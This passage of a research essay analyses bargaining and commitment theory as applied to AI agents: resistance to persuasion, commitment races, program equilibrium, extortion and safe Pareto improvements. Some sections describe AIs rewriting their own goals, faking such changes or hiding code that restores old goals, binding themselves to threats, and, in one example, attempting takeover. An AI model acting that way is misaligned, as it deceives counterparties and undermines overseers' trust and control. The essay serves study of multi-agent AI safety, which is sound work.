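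If the other party may plead as often as it likes, and each attempt is independent of the others, a small difference in resistance has a large effect. An agent with a *q* of 0.10 keeps 7, but one with a *q* of 0.11 ends up with 5, because the other party pleads until it succeeds. This takes about nine pleas on average, at a total cost of 1.8, so the other party is left with 3.2 instead of 3. It gains only 0.2 of the 2 that the agent loses, and the rest is spent on pleading.

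As with the search for a message that breaks a promise, an agent needs more resistance when attempts are cheaper or the stakes are higher. If there is 1,000 to divide instead of 10 and a plea still costs 0.2, *q* must be at most 1 in 1,000. An agent that is firm enough to haggle over a used bicycle may therefore be much too easy to persuade to handle the sale of a company.

The *q* in this calculation is the other party's estimate, so an agent that never gives way will still face a lot of pleading if it can't show this. If people think an agent is immovable, it may get 7 for a while even if it gives way easily, but this won't last if they can rent the same model and practise on it.

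### Commitments that sometimes fail

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in which commitments can fail. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes and extends it. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If the demands add up to more than the amount available, each bargainer learns how much he would lose by backing down. Each then either sticks to his demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

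Crawford found that bargainers can usually avoid breakdown when commitments are likely to hold, but that some risk of breakdown becomes unavoidable when commitments are unlikely enough to hold.

A simple version of the model in Dutta's paper helps to explain this. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum, and the high cost has a probability of 0.4 for each bargainer, independently. There is again 10 to divide. If both plan to ask for 5, one of them can do better by asking for 7.5:

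| What happens | Probability | What he gets by asking for 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can back down | 0.16 | 0 |
| Only the other can back down | 0.24 | 7.5 |
| Only he can back down | 0.24 | 5 |
| Both can, and both do | 0.36 | 6.25 |

His average is 5.25, so the even split doesn't last. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that neither side gains by changing alone, both ask for 7. They fail to agree 16% of the time and get 4.2 each on average. Each gambles that he will be stuck and the other won't. The gamble is less attractive when commitments usually hold, because then both are usually stuck.

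The result depends on the details of the model. Dutta found that breakdown disappears if the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, both sides face the same cost, and each observes it with a little error. Asking for more then makes it harder for the other side to give way, which discourages large demands. In a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, which Dutta discusses, some breakdown always occurs. Bargainers in that model use a device that either holds them to their demand or forces them to back down, with fixed probabilities. Dutta objects that it is hard to see what would force someone to back down regardless of what the other side does. A persuadable AI agent may be an example, since the right message can make it give way when it would have won by waiting.

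#### When backing down is expensive

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) models bargaining that can last as many rounds as the parties need. In each round, both announce demands. If the demands conflict, either side can accept the other's offer, but it pays a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. If both refuse, they try again in the next round, and both dislike delay. Such penalties exist in real life. Voters punish a leader who retreats from a public demand, a union may dismiss an official who settles for less, and many people hate to lose face.

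In the simplest case, the first bargainer suffers a penalty of *k*₁ for each unit he concedes, and the second a penalty of *k*₂. Dutta assumes the two know each other well enough to avoid any outcome when another available one would be better for both. If they are also equally patient, they agree at once, and the ratio of the second bargainer's share to the first's lies between *k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) and (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁. With penalties of 3 and 1, the first bargainer gets between 6 and 8 out of 10. With penalties of 30 and 10, he gets between 7.3 and 7.6. As the penalties grow in the same proportion, his share approaches 7.5, where the shares are in the same 3-to-1 ratio as the penalties.

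This supports Schelling's claim that a bargainer gains by increasing the penalty he would face for backing down. He never incurs the penalty, because the two sides agree before either backs down. This advantage has a limit, though, because a demand that leaves the opponent almost nothing also leaves him no room to concede, which strengthens his commitment as well as the demander's.

In the limit of very high penalties, Dutta's model picks the Kalai solution, which fixes the ratio between the two sides' gains, so a high penalty doesn't make a bargainer greedy about everything. Suppose two players with equal penalties and equal patience divide 100 chips. If one can cash each chip for three dollars and the other for one, the first gets only 25 chips, and each player receives 75 dollars.

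### Passing for obstinate

A bargainer may also gain by pretending to be obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's 2000 model, each side has a small chance of being truly obstinate, meaning that it always makes the same demand and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer can copy that demand and hold out, and the other side can't tell whether the obstinacy is real. Each then waits for the other to give way. Someone who asks for more has to wait longer, which makes moderate demands attractive. Abreu and Gul found that even a tiny chance of real obstinacy leads to one predictable division, which depends on how patient the two sides are.

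Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, shows that this prediction depends on Abreu and Gul's assumption that obstinate bargainers don't choose their demands. In her model they do choose, knowing that they won't be able to retreat. Any feasible payoff and any length of delay can then occur, because people may take one demand as a sign of obstinacy and another as a sign of bluffing, and many different patterns of such beliefs are self-sustaining.

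Sanktjohanser's version seems closer to AI agents, because whoever writes an agent's instructions chooses its demand knowing that the agent won't move. An agent with locked instructions does resemble Abreu and Gul's obstinate type, which Sanktjohanser compares to an employee who delivers a manager's demand and can't negotiate or report back. If her version is the better fit, theory gives little guidance about the prices that a few immovable agents would produce in a market.

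Both models also assume that an ordinary bargainer can hold out for as long as he chooses, which a persuadable agent can't do. In the example of the demand for 7, suppose each plea works 30% of the time on an ordinary agent and never on an obstinate one, and the other party starts out believing that one agent in ten is obstinate. Each failed plea makes it think obstinacy more likely. After nine failures it puts the chance above two thirds, so another plea is no longer worth 0.2 and the other party stops pleading. Only 4% of ordinary agents last that long. Abreu and Gul's bluffers profit from a reputation for obstinacy because they decide when to stop bluffing. An agent that the right message can persuade doesn't control when it gives in, so it can't rely on bluffing and has to actually be resistant.

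Sanktjohanser describes a 2014 model of international crises by Ozyurt, in which leaders face a political penalty for backing down. A larger penalty helps a leader only if he already has the stronger position. This conflicts with Dutta's result that a bargainer always gains by raising his own penalty. How much a bargainer gains, and sometimes whether he gains at all, therefore depends on the kind of negotiation.

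### Hard to persuade but open to proof

In these bargaining models, the other side wants a bigger share and has no useful information to offer. In practice, it often has useful information or could find some, and the listener's resistance then affects how much it tries to find out. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) studies this using Bayesian persuasion, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The persuader chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result truthfully. The listener knows which investigation the persuader chose and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

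In their example, a regulator must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break. She wants to keep it only if the firms would otherwise move abroad, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that they would. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. The industry's lobbyists want her to keep the tax break either way. Without their input, she would abolish it and be right 70% of the time.

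The lobbyists commission a study that always recommends keeping the tax break if the firms would leave without it, and recommends keeping it three times in seven if they would stay. When the regulator reads a recommendation to keep the tax break, the chance that the firms would leave is exactly one half, and the model assumes that she follows the recommendation when she is indifferent. She now keeps the tax break 60% of the time, which helps the lobbyists, but she is right only 70% of the time, the same as without the study.

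She can resist by publicly promising to abolish the tax break, so that keeping it would damage her credibility. If the damage is *κ*, she will keep the tax break only when the chance that the firms would leave is at least (1 + *κ*)/2. The lobbyists then need a better study. The formulas that Tsakas and colleagues derive give these results:

| Her cost of giving in | Tax break kept | Right decisions | Her average gain |
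|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0 or 1, with equal chances | 30% | 100% | 0.85 |
| More than 1 | Never | 70% | 0.70 |

A fixed cost improves her decisions, but she bears that cost each time she gives in, which exactly cancels the benefit. She does better if the lobbyists don't know the cost when they design the study. For instance, she could ask for legal advice that will arrive after they design it and has an even chance of opposing the tax break. With a weak study, the lobbyists would succeed 60% of the time if the advice didn't oppose the tax break and never if it did, or 30% overall. With a complete study, they would succeed whenever the firms really would leave, which is also 30% of the time, so they lose nothing by providing the complete one. The best scheme of this kind gives the cost an even chance of being zero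 and otherwise spreads it evenly between 0 and 1, which raises her average gain to 0.925.

If the cost is above 1, even proof that the firms are leaving won't persuade the regulator. The lobbyists then have no reason to tell her anything, and she is no better off than she was at the start. In this model, the listener does best by being hard to persuade but still accepting proof.

The comparison with AI agents holds only in part, because the lobbyists can't lie and the regulator never reasons badly. Someone who wants to mislead a language model can invent a study, and a higher standard of proof may only lead him to invent a more impressive one. An agent gets the regulator's benefit if it can check the evidence for itself.

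### An AI that changes its own goals

A principal or a developer normally decides how stubborn an agent will be. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, would change its own stubbornness. They represent its goals with a utility function, which scores every outcome.

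An AI that wants paperclips would ordinarily reject a switch to wanting thumbtacks, because it would judge the switch by the number of paperclips that resulted. But if others can see its goals and treat it according to them, changing them may get it more of what it originally wanted. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this point in 2008, with the example of an AI that deters attackers by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals.

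Miller and colleagues apply the idea to bargaining. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly altered itself to hate receiving less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80, but if both have made that alteration, both will get nothing. An AI could also make itself hate breaking its word or giving in to blackmail. It might particularly want protection against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone threatens a harm so enormous that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems to justify paying. An agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes is open to this kind of persuasion because it reasons carefully.

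An AI's power to rewrite itself also makes it harder to trust. It could cheat one partner and then alter itself to win over the next, so its reputation would restrain it less. It might only pretend to change, or hide a program that later restores its old goals. And once everyone knows that it could make itself honest, failing to do so will count against it.

New goals need protection too. In one of Miller and colleagues' stories, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each changes itself to value both equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI, which originally wanted paperclips, now hates them, even though it consented to every change. It could have prevented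 this by refusing any later change that would be a loss by its original goal, but an ally would find its new goal less reassuring if it still protected the old one.

This is speculation about ideally rational machines with explicit goals, which today's language-model agents don't have. But a company that sells negotiating agents has the same incentive as Miller and colleagues' AI, which would alter itself. The company can train its agents to be stubborn and advertise that they are, and it can do this much more easily.

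### What a deaf agent misses

An agent that ignores what people tell it will sometimes lose a deal because it missed a relevant fact. Suppose one in five of the parties it meets has an offer of 4 from someone else. If the agent demands 7 and leaves 3, those parties will walk away.

| How the agent treats a claim to have a better offer | What the agent gets on average |
|---|---|
| It ignores the claim and always demands 7 | 5.6 |
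| It believes the claim and settles for 6 | 6.0 |
| It checks the claim and settles for 6 only if it is true | 6.8 |

If an agent believes anyone who claims to have another offer, everyone will claim to have one, and the agent will always get 6. Even so, an agent that ignores such claims does better only if fewer than one party in seven really has another offer. Checking the claims is better than either approach if it costs less than the 0.8 it adds here.

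An agent that can't be persuaded also turns down proposals that would benefit both sides. Schelling describes two neighbours who could dig a drainage ditch that would cost $1,000 and be worth $800 to each of them. Neither would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would be $300 better off. An agent with firm instructions never to contribute to a neighbour's building work would protect its owner from some bad requests, but it would also refuse this good one.

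The most serious drawback is that mistakes become permanent. Hammond and colleagues list "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the risks of AI agents that can bind themselves. The mistake may lie in the instructions, in the agent's reading of them, or in a fact that was true when the agent committed itself but no longer is. Schelling noticed that when a threat fails to deter, both sides would like to undo it but may be unable to. A human negotiator who misjudges the market finds out after losing a few deals. If a thousand copies of an agent share a wrong belief about what the other side can afford, and none of them listens, they may lose a thousand deals before their owner looks at the results.

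### Honest promises, refusals and extortion

The data-cleaning agent that nobody can talk out of its work is a good partner, but the same trait can also make it a good extortionist. Suppose an attacker threatens to destroy data worth 5 to its owner unless the owner pays 3, and carrying out the threat would cost the attacker 1.

Suppose the attacker has bound himself to carry out the threat if the owner refuses. If the owner pays with probability *v*, the attacker expects 3*v* − (1 − *v*), which is positive only if *v* is above one quarter. An owner whose agent is known to pay in fewer than a quarter of such cases therefore isn't worth threatening. Near-immunity is again enough to deter the attacker, as long as he knows about it before he binds himself.

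The owner's decision depends on two probabilities: *t*, that the attacker will carry out the threat if she refuses, and *g*, that he will spare the data if she pays. Refusing costs her 5*t* on average and paying costs her 3 + 5(1 − *g*), so she should pay only if *t* + *g* is more than 1.6. An attacker can't extort anything if he is too soft-hearted to carry out the threat, or if he would probably destroy the data even after being paid. Schelling made the same point about nuclear deterrence, where the threat of destruction works only with an implied promise to hold back if the enemy complies. Making an agent's promises more reliable therefore raises *g* and makes extortion more profitable.

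The ability to make a binding promise can save a victim or endanger him. In another of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him, so both would benefit if the prisoner could bind himself to silence. The secret ballot, by contrast, protects a voter by preventing him from proving how he voted. He can't sell his vote, but nobody can usefully threaten him for it either. An agent whose word is completely reliable gives up this protection, because an extortionist who forces a promise out of it knows that it will keep the promise.

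#### Whether to build it

Resistance to persuasion does the most good when it makes possible a trade that benefits both sides, as in the data-cleaning example. When an agent is firm about price and gets 7 instead of 5, the extra 2 comes from somebody else. If every negotiator used such an agent, the advantages would mostly cancel out, but some deals would still be lost. Resistance to extortion benefits everyone except extortionists, since they make fewer threats when fewer people pay.

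The argument against building such agents is that developers can't easily give them the useful kinds of firmness without the harmful ones. Hammond and colleagues identify threats and extortion as a risk of greater commitment ability, and propose research into limiting the power to commit. But if only careful developers observed such a limit, their own agents would be open to other people's threats. A better approach is to make an agent firm about keeping its promises and refusing to pay extortionists, but open to argument about its demands and unable to bind itself to a threat. The principal's power to halt the agent already helps, since it weakens threats far more than it weakens promises backed by a deposit.

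Such an agent would have to recognise extortion, and Miller and colleagues doubt that anyone can define it neatly. A barista who won't hand over a coffee without $3.95 is also withholding something until she gets paid. Schelling's account of threats suggests testing whether the other side says it will do something that it would have no reason to do once the agent had refused. The barista passes, because giving away coffee would cost her money, and the attacker who would pay 1 to destroy the data fails. But a negotiator who would rather get nothing than accept less than an even split also fails, and many people would call him fair. The agent would also have to know the other side's real incentives, which an extortionist will misrepresent if he can.

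## Commitment races between agents that cannot be talked round

If nobody can talk an agent out of a demand, the agent does best to make its demand before the other side does. When both sides use such agents, both have reason to hurry, and they may bind themselves to demands that can't both be met. This is a commitment race. Kokotajlo (2019) set out the general argument in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, though he described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

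### Why it pays to commit early

The argument concerns "consequentialists", by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the present situation came about. (Someone who refuses on principle to pay a blackmailer is not a consequentialist in this sense.) It runs as follows:

1. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
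2. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat is in place, giving in has better consequences than refusing.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that commits itself first can therefore largely dictate what the other does.
4. So each wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has done, and before it has thought for long.
5. Two agents that commit themselves in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, which neither can withdraw.

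The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both crash.

The fourth step is the strangest, because knowing more normally helps a decision-maker but here it can hurt. An agent that learns of the other's commitment will adapt to it, and an opponent that foresees this has a reason to commit. An agent is first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. Because an agent can lose its lead just by working out what the other will probably do and starting to adapt, it has a reason to commit while it knows little.

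Kokotajlo illustrates the fifth step with two AIs that think briefly about commitment races and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Suppose, for example, that A and B must share 100 units of computing power, and that A can use any amount but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B in the Nash solution, A demands 66.7 units and B demands 50, for a total of 116.7. Each thinks its own demand is fair and that the other is trying to bully it.

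*The Commitment Races problem* also answers several objections. One is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. But people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI may only need to edit its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. Another objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all be better off if they all thought for longer, but that each gains by committing before it has finished thinking. This reply shows that agents have a motive to hurry, but whether that motive outweighs their motive to think depends on what they stand to win and lose.

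### Two demands for 60%

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda with a simpler example. Two AIs want the same resource. Each will have a successor bargain for it, and can lock that successor into demanding 60%. Verifying what the other AI has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

Suppose that the resource is worth 100, that the two would otherwise split it equally, and that a fight destroys all of it.

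| | B locks in 60 | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60 | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| A does not | A gets 40, B gets 60 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

Let *x* be A's estimate of the probability that B locks in its demand. Locking gives A 60(1 − *x*) on average, and not locking gives it 50(1 − *x*) + 40*x*, so locking is better if *x* is below 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks 20% of the time, they fight 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average. But their estimates may be wrong. If each thinks the other has only a 10% chance of locking, both lock and both get nothing.

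The delay in verifying a lock matters even if each AI would hold back once it saw that the other had locked. Suppose each picks a random moment within an hour to lock, and verification takes six minutes. Then 19% of the time, both lock because the second acts before it can verify the first's lock. If the fear of coming second makes both pick a moment within the first ten minutes, this happens 84% of the time.

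The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the AIs may refuse to lock in a demand that lapses if the other side has locked in an incompatible one, because an opponent that knows the demand will lapse can make a high demand of its own. This may happen even though such a demand might seem safer. Suppose an AI backs down with probability *r* when it finds that the other has locked in 60. If only one backs down, it gets 40, and if both do, they split equally.

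| Probability of backing down (*r*) | Average for each if both have locked | What a latecomer gets by locking in 60 and never backing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 45.5 | 42 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 |

A latecomer that accepts the first AI's demand gets 40, so it will challenge any AI whose *r* is above two thirds. Being hard to talk round therefore makes an early demand worth making, but it also makes a collision impossible to repair, since two AIs with an *r* of zero will fight even after both have understood their mistake.

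Making agents slightly easier to talk down doesn't necessarily make a race less dangerous. An *r* of one half deters latecomers and cuts the AIs' losses in a collision by three quarters, but a milder collision also does less to deter locking. Each AI gains by locking unless it thinks the other is at least 80% likely to lock. In equilibrium they fight 16% of the time instead of 4%, and each averages 42 instead of 48.

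### What an agent can do before bargaining begins

The 60% example gives each AI only one decision, whether to lock. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a richer model in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, bargain according to programs. Each program is a rule that uses information about the other side's program and other facts to determine what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

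The model has two phases, divided by a time *T*, when each AI first knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands. At any moment before *T*, each AI can commit itself, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.

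The commitments may be partial. Alice might promise never to accept less than half and leave everything else open, or hand the bargaining to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice. A partial commitment gives her some early protection without forcing her to settle every detail while she still knows little. This weakens Kokotajlo's argument a little, because an agent doesn't have to choose between binding itself completely and waiting unprotected.

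An agent that closes a channel is like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters. Suppose Alice is working on a program that would share the resource fairly and resist excessive demands, but she can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob could lock in a demand for 80% in the meantime, but he would do so only if he expected her to hear of it and adapt. She can show him that he has no influence over her by closing her channel until her program is ready. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob may do the same. An AI agent that closes its channel makes itself temporarily impossible to persuade because it can't yet resist persuasion selectively.

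DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, neither side has private information, and only two agents interact, which leaves out reputation. He doesn't assume that the agents are in equilibrium, so they may be wrong about each other's commitments, as the two AIs with the 10% estimates were.

### Programs that read each other

If each agent's program can read the other's, neither has to guess what the other will do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in 2004, under the name "program equilibrium". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea using the Prisoner's Dilemma.

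Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In an ordinary game played once, both defect. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces an agreement. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), descriptions of this program go back to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

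Its weakness is that it recognises only exact copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment that doesn't change what the program does would make the other side defect.

Later programs base their choice on what the other program will do. One of them cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two copies of this program meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that they cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

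Another program, which Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and does the same. When it plays a copy of itself, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates unconditionally, and every earlier step then copies that move. A player who always defects against it gets an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, well below the 2 from mutual cooperation.

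Such programs respond to what the other program is, and nothing the other side says can move them. They therefore combine a firm refusal to be exploited with a willingness to cooperate, which an unconditional demand can't do. (This depends on being able to read the program that is really running, which is a problem of its own.)

Reading each other's programs doesn't end the race, because in many negotiations the two sides want different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals.

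| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant could submit a stubborn program, which always picks its principal's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which picks the favourite slot unless the other program is the stubborn one, and then gives way. If the other program is flexible with probability *f* and otherwise stubborn, the stubborn program earns 3*f* on average and the flexible one earns 1 − *f*. Being stubborn is therefore better if *f* is above one quarter. If both assistants believe that it is, both submit stubborn programs and there is no meeting. This can happen even though each program can read the other perfectly, because the assistants have to choose their programs first.

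### Telling a secret only to the right program

Private information can also cause a collision. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army, and offers it a share of the territory.

Suppose that the territory is worth 1, that each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and that the second country would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. The second country will accept any offer of at least 0.6 if strong, or at least 0.2 if weak. If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk war. A strong country could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the gap in its defences. A strong country refuses the inspection because the first country would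 then offer it only 0.6, the same as it expects to get from fighting, and could also attack the gap.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals the secret only if the other side's device is bound to play its part in an agreed settlement. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the others punished it as harshly as they could. These include all the efficient outcomes, where no side can do better without another doing worse.

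Another version uses programs that check each other's behaviour, so the devices need not be identical, but an agent that cheats can sometimes gain a little.

An agent that shows the other side its program may give away its secret by doing so. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box where they can inspect each other fully. The copies report only what each side agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to reveal more. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions were this transparent at the time of writing. Their result also allows many settlements, so the two sides may bind themselves to different ones. The box removes one reason for war, but the sides can still race to set the terms.

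### Commitments that stay tentative

A slower kind of commitment would give the two AIs time to notice a collision. A proposal called the boomerang protocol relies on a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, which applies three rules:

- Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after its maker publishes it.
- Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke the commitment, which nobody can read until afterwards.
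- This decision may depend on what happens to another commitment only if that other commitment becomes final earlier.

In the 60% example, suppose Alice publishes her demand one second before Bob publishes his. Both see the clash during the tentative period. The rules let Bob seal the decision "if Alice keeps her demand, I revoke mine", but they don't let Alice make her decision depend on Bob's. She keeps her demand and his lapses, so Alice gets 60% and Bob gets 40%, instead of both getting nothing. Another rule lets the later party offer a new deal, and the earlier party drop its demand on condition that the offer becomes final. The tentative period must last longer than the AIs need to verify each other's demands.

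Decisions are sealed because an agent that could reveal its decision early would start a new race to do so. To prevent this, anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment. But an agent could avoid this restriction by announcing its decision and hiring a trusted proxy to seal it. Bob might also stand firm despite coming second, to earn a reputation for ruthlessness that will help him later.

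The protocol's biggest difficulty is preventing agents from making faster commitments elsewhere, and an agent that expects to win a race has little reason to join. Even if every agent joins, they will still race to publish first. The protocol makes losing much less dangerous, since the loser gets 40, but it rewards speed just as much as before.

### Deciding in advance what to learn from

Some decision theorists hope that a better theory of rational choice would end commitment races. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if a different action looks better now. In the standard example, a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid him on heads. An ordinary agent sees no reason to pay once the coin has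 landed heads, so it never receives the $1,000 on tails. An updateless agent would pay on heads, so it gains $450 on average.

An updateless agent can plan to refuse a bully's demand even if the bully has already committed itself, so it need not be the coward in Kokotajlo's argument. A bully that foresees the refusal has nothing to gain by committing. Defenders of updateless decision theory conclude that such an agent never needs to avoid information, because it has already decided which discoveries will affect its actions.

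Critics accept this but deny that it ends the race, because the agent must still choose its plan using the beliefs it started with. In the 60% example, an agent that initially gives the other side a 10% chance of locking will plan to lock, whatever it learns later. Two such agents will fight, though both have followed the theory exactly. If they instead plan to give way to a committed opponent, they invite others to exploit them. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which explains why an agent might be tempted to become updateless too soon.

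Greater intelligence on both sides may not help, although some argue that very intelligent agents would surely find a way to coordinate. The task gets harder as the opponent gets smarter, like beating a copy of oneself at Go. Another suggestion is for agents to let their calculations, but not their observations, change their plans. Thinking would then never count against an agent, though such an agent might lose some bargains to agents that refuse to think.

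The critics' argument seems stronger to me, because updatelessness moves the race back to the choice of starting beliefs, and nothing guarantees that two agents' beliefs will be compatible. Still, the theory directs designers to the right question of which later messages should be allowed to affect the agent.

### A solution that its author came to doubt

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI would not need to rush to commit. It considers AIs advanced enough to learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. Each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before running the simulation. Since neither has seen the other's demand when it commits, neither can gain by threatening the other, and both should ask for about half.

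The post adds a rule to limit the losses from small mistakes. Suppose both sides commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the second part of the rule, a side could demand 70% at no risk to itself, in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%. Larger mistakes lead to much larger losses. If both sides demanded 60%, each would keep only 20%.

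Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its commitment that makes it give way to any opponent that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, since it can't encourage opponents that don't know about it, and it avoids some fights. But if AIs adopt it, opponents that bind themselves without thinking will win, and the race to commit in ignorance returns. The author still thought the rule might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

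### Making a collision less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair, whereas the lack of such agreement ruined Kokotajlo's two AIs. The agents keep their demands but agree on something less destructive than war if those demands turn out to be incompatible. For example, two parties who would fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the fight would.

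One way to do this is to give a successor a surrogate goal, a new and otherwise pointless concern for others to threaten. In the earlier example, an attacker threatens to destroy data worth 5 unless the owner pays 3. The owner could build her agent to dislike the display of a harmless picture slightly more than the loss of the data, and to pay to prevent the display as often as it would pay to protect the data. If displaying the picture costs the attacker less than destroying the data, he will threaten to display it instead. When the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, the owner still has her data.

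The other main way is a renegotiation clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that first checks whether the other side's program has such a clause too. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy. In the scheduling example, two stubborn assistants could fall back on slot 3, which gives each principal a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

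The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more alarming example, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation clauses, both keep their demands, but if the demands conflict, each attempts a takeover without using the device. This outcome is still bad, but both prefer it to the device going off.

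#### Whether agents would accept the clause

The two sides may propose different improvements, which would revive the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program. The programs then choose an outcome that is in both sets. Under certain assumptions, they show that each side loses nothing by adding outcomes that give the other no more than the larger of what it would have got anyway and what it would have got by conceding completely. If both sides do this, each is guaranteed at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. This minimum is 1 in the scheduling example and 40 in the 60% example.

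This approach assumes that each side is sure the other won't punish it for having a clause, that both commit at the same time, and that each can verify how the other's program would have behaved in situations that didn't arise. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that one of the published algorithms needs revision because it offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation.

Another problem is that a softer landing encourages larger demands. If both AIs in the 60% example get 40 after a collision, locking in the demand is never worse than not locking, and it is better whenever the other side might hold back. So both lock, and each gets 40, compared with an average of 48 in the equilibrium without the clause. (That average assumes that both judge the risk correctly, whereas the 40 doesn't.)

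The agenda considers two conditions that might prevent this. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side accepts the clause. The stronger one requires the agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse the clause. An AI that locks in a demand of 60 because it expects the clause to protect it can meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether the stronger condition is necessary.

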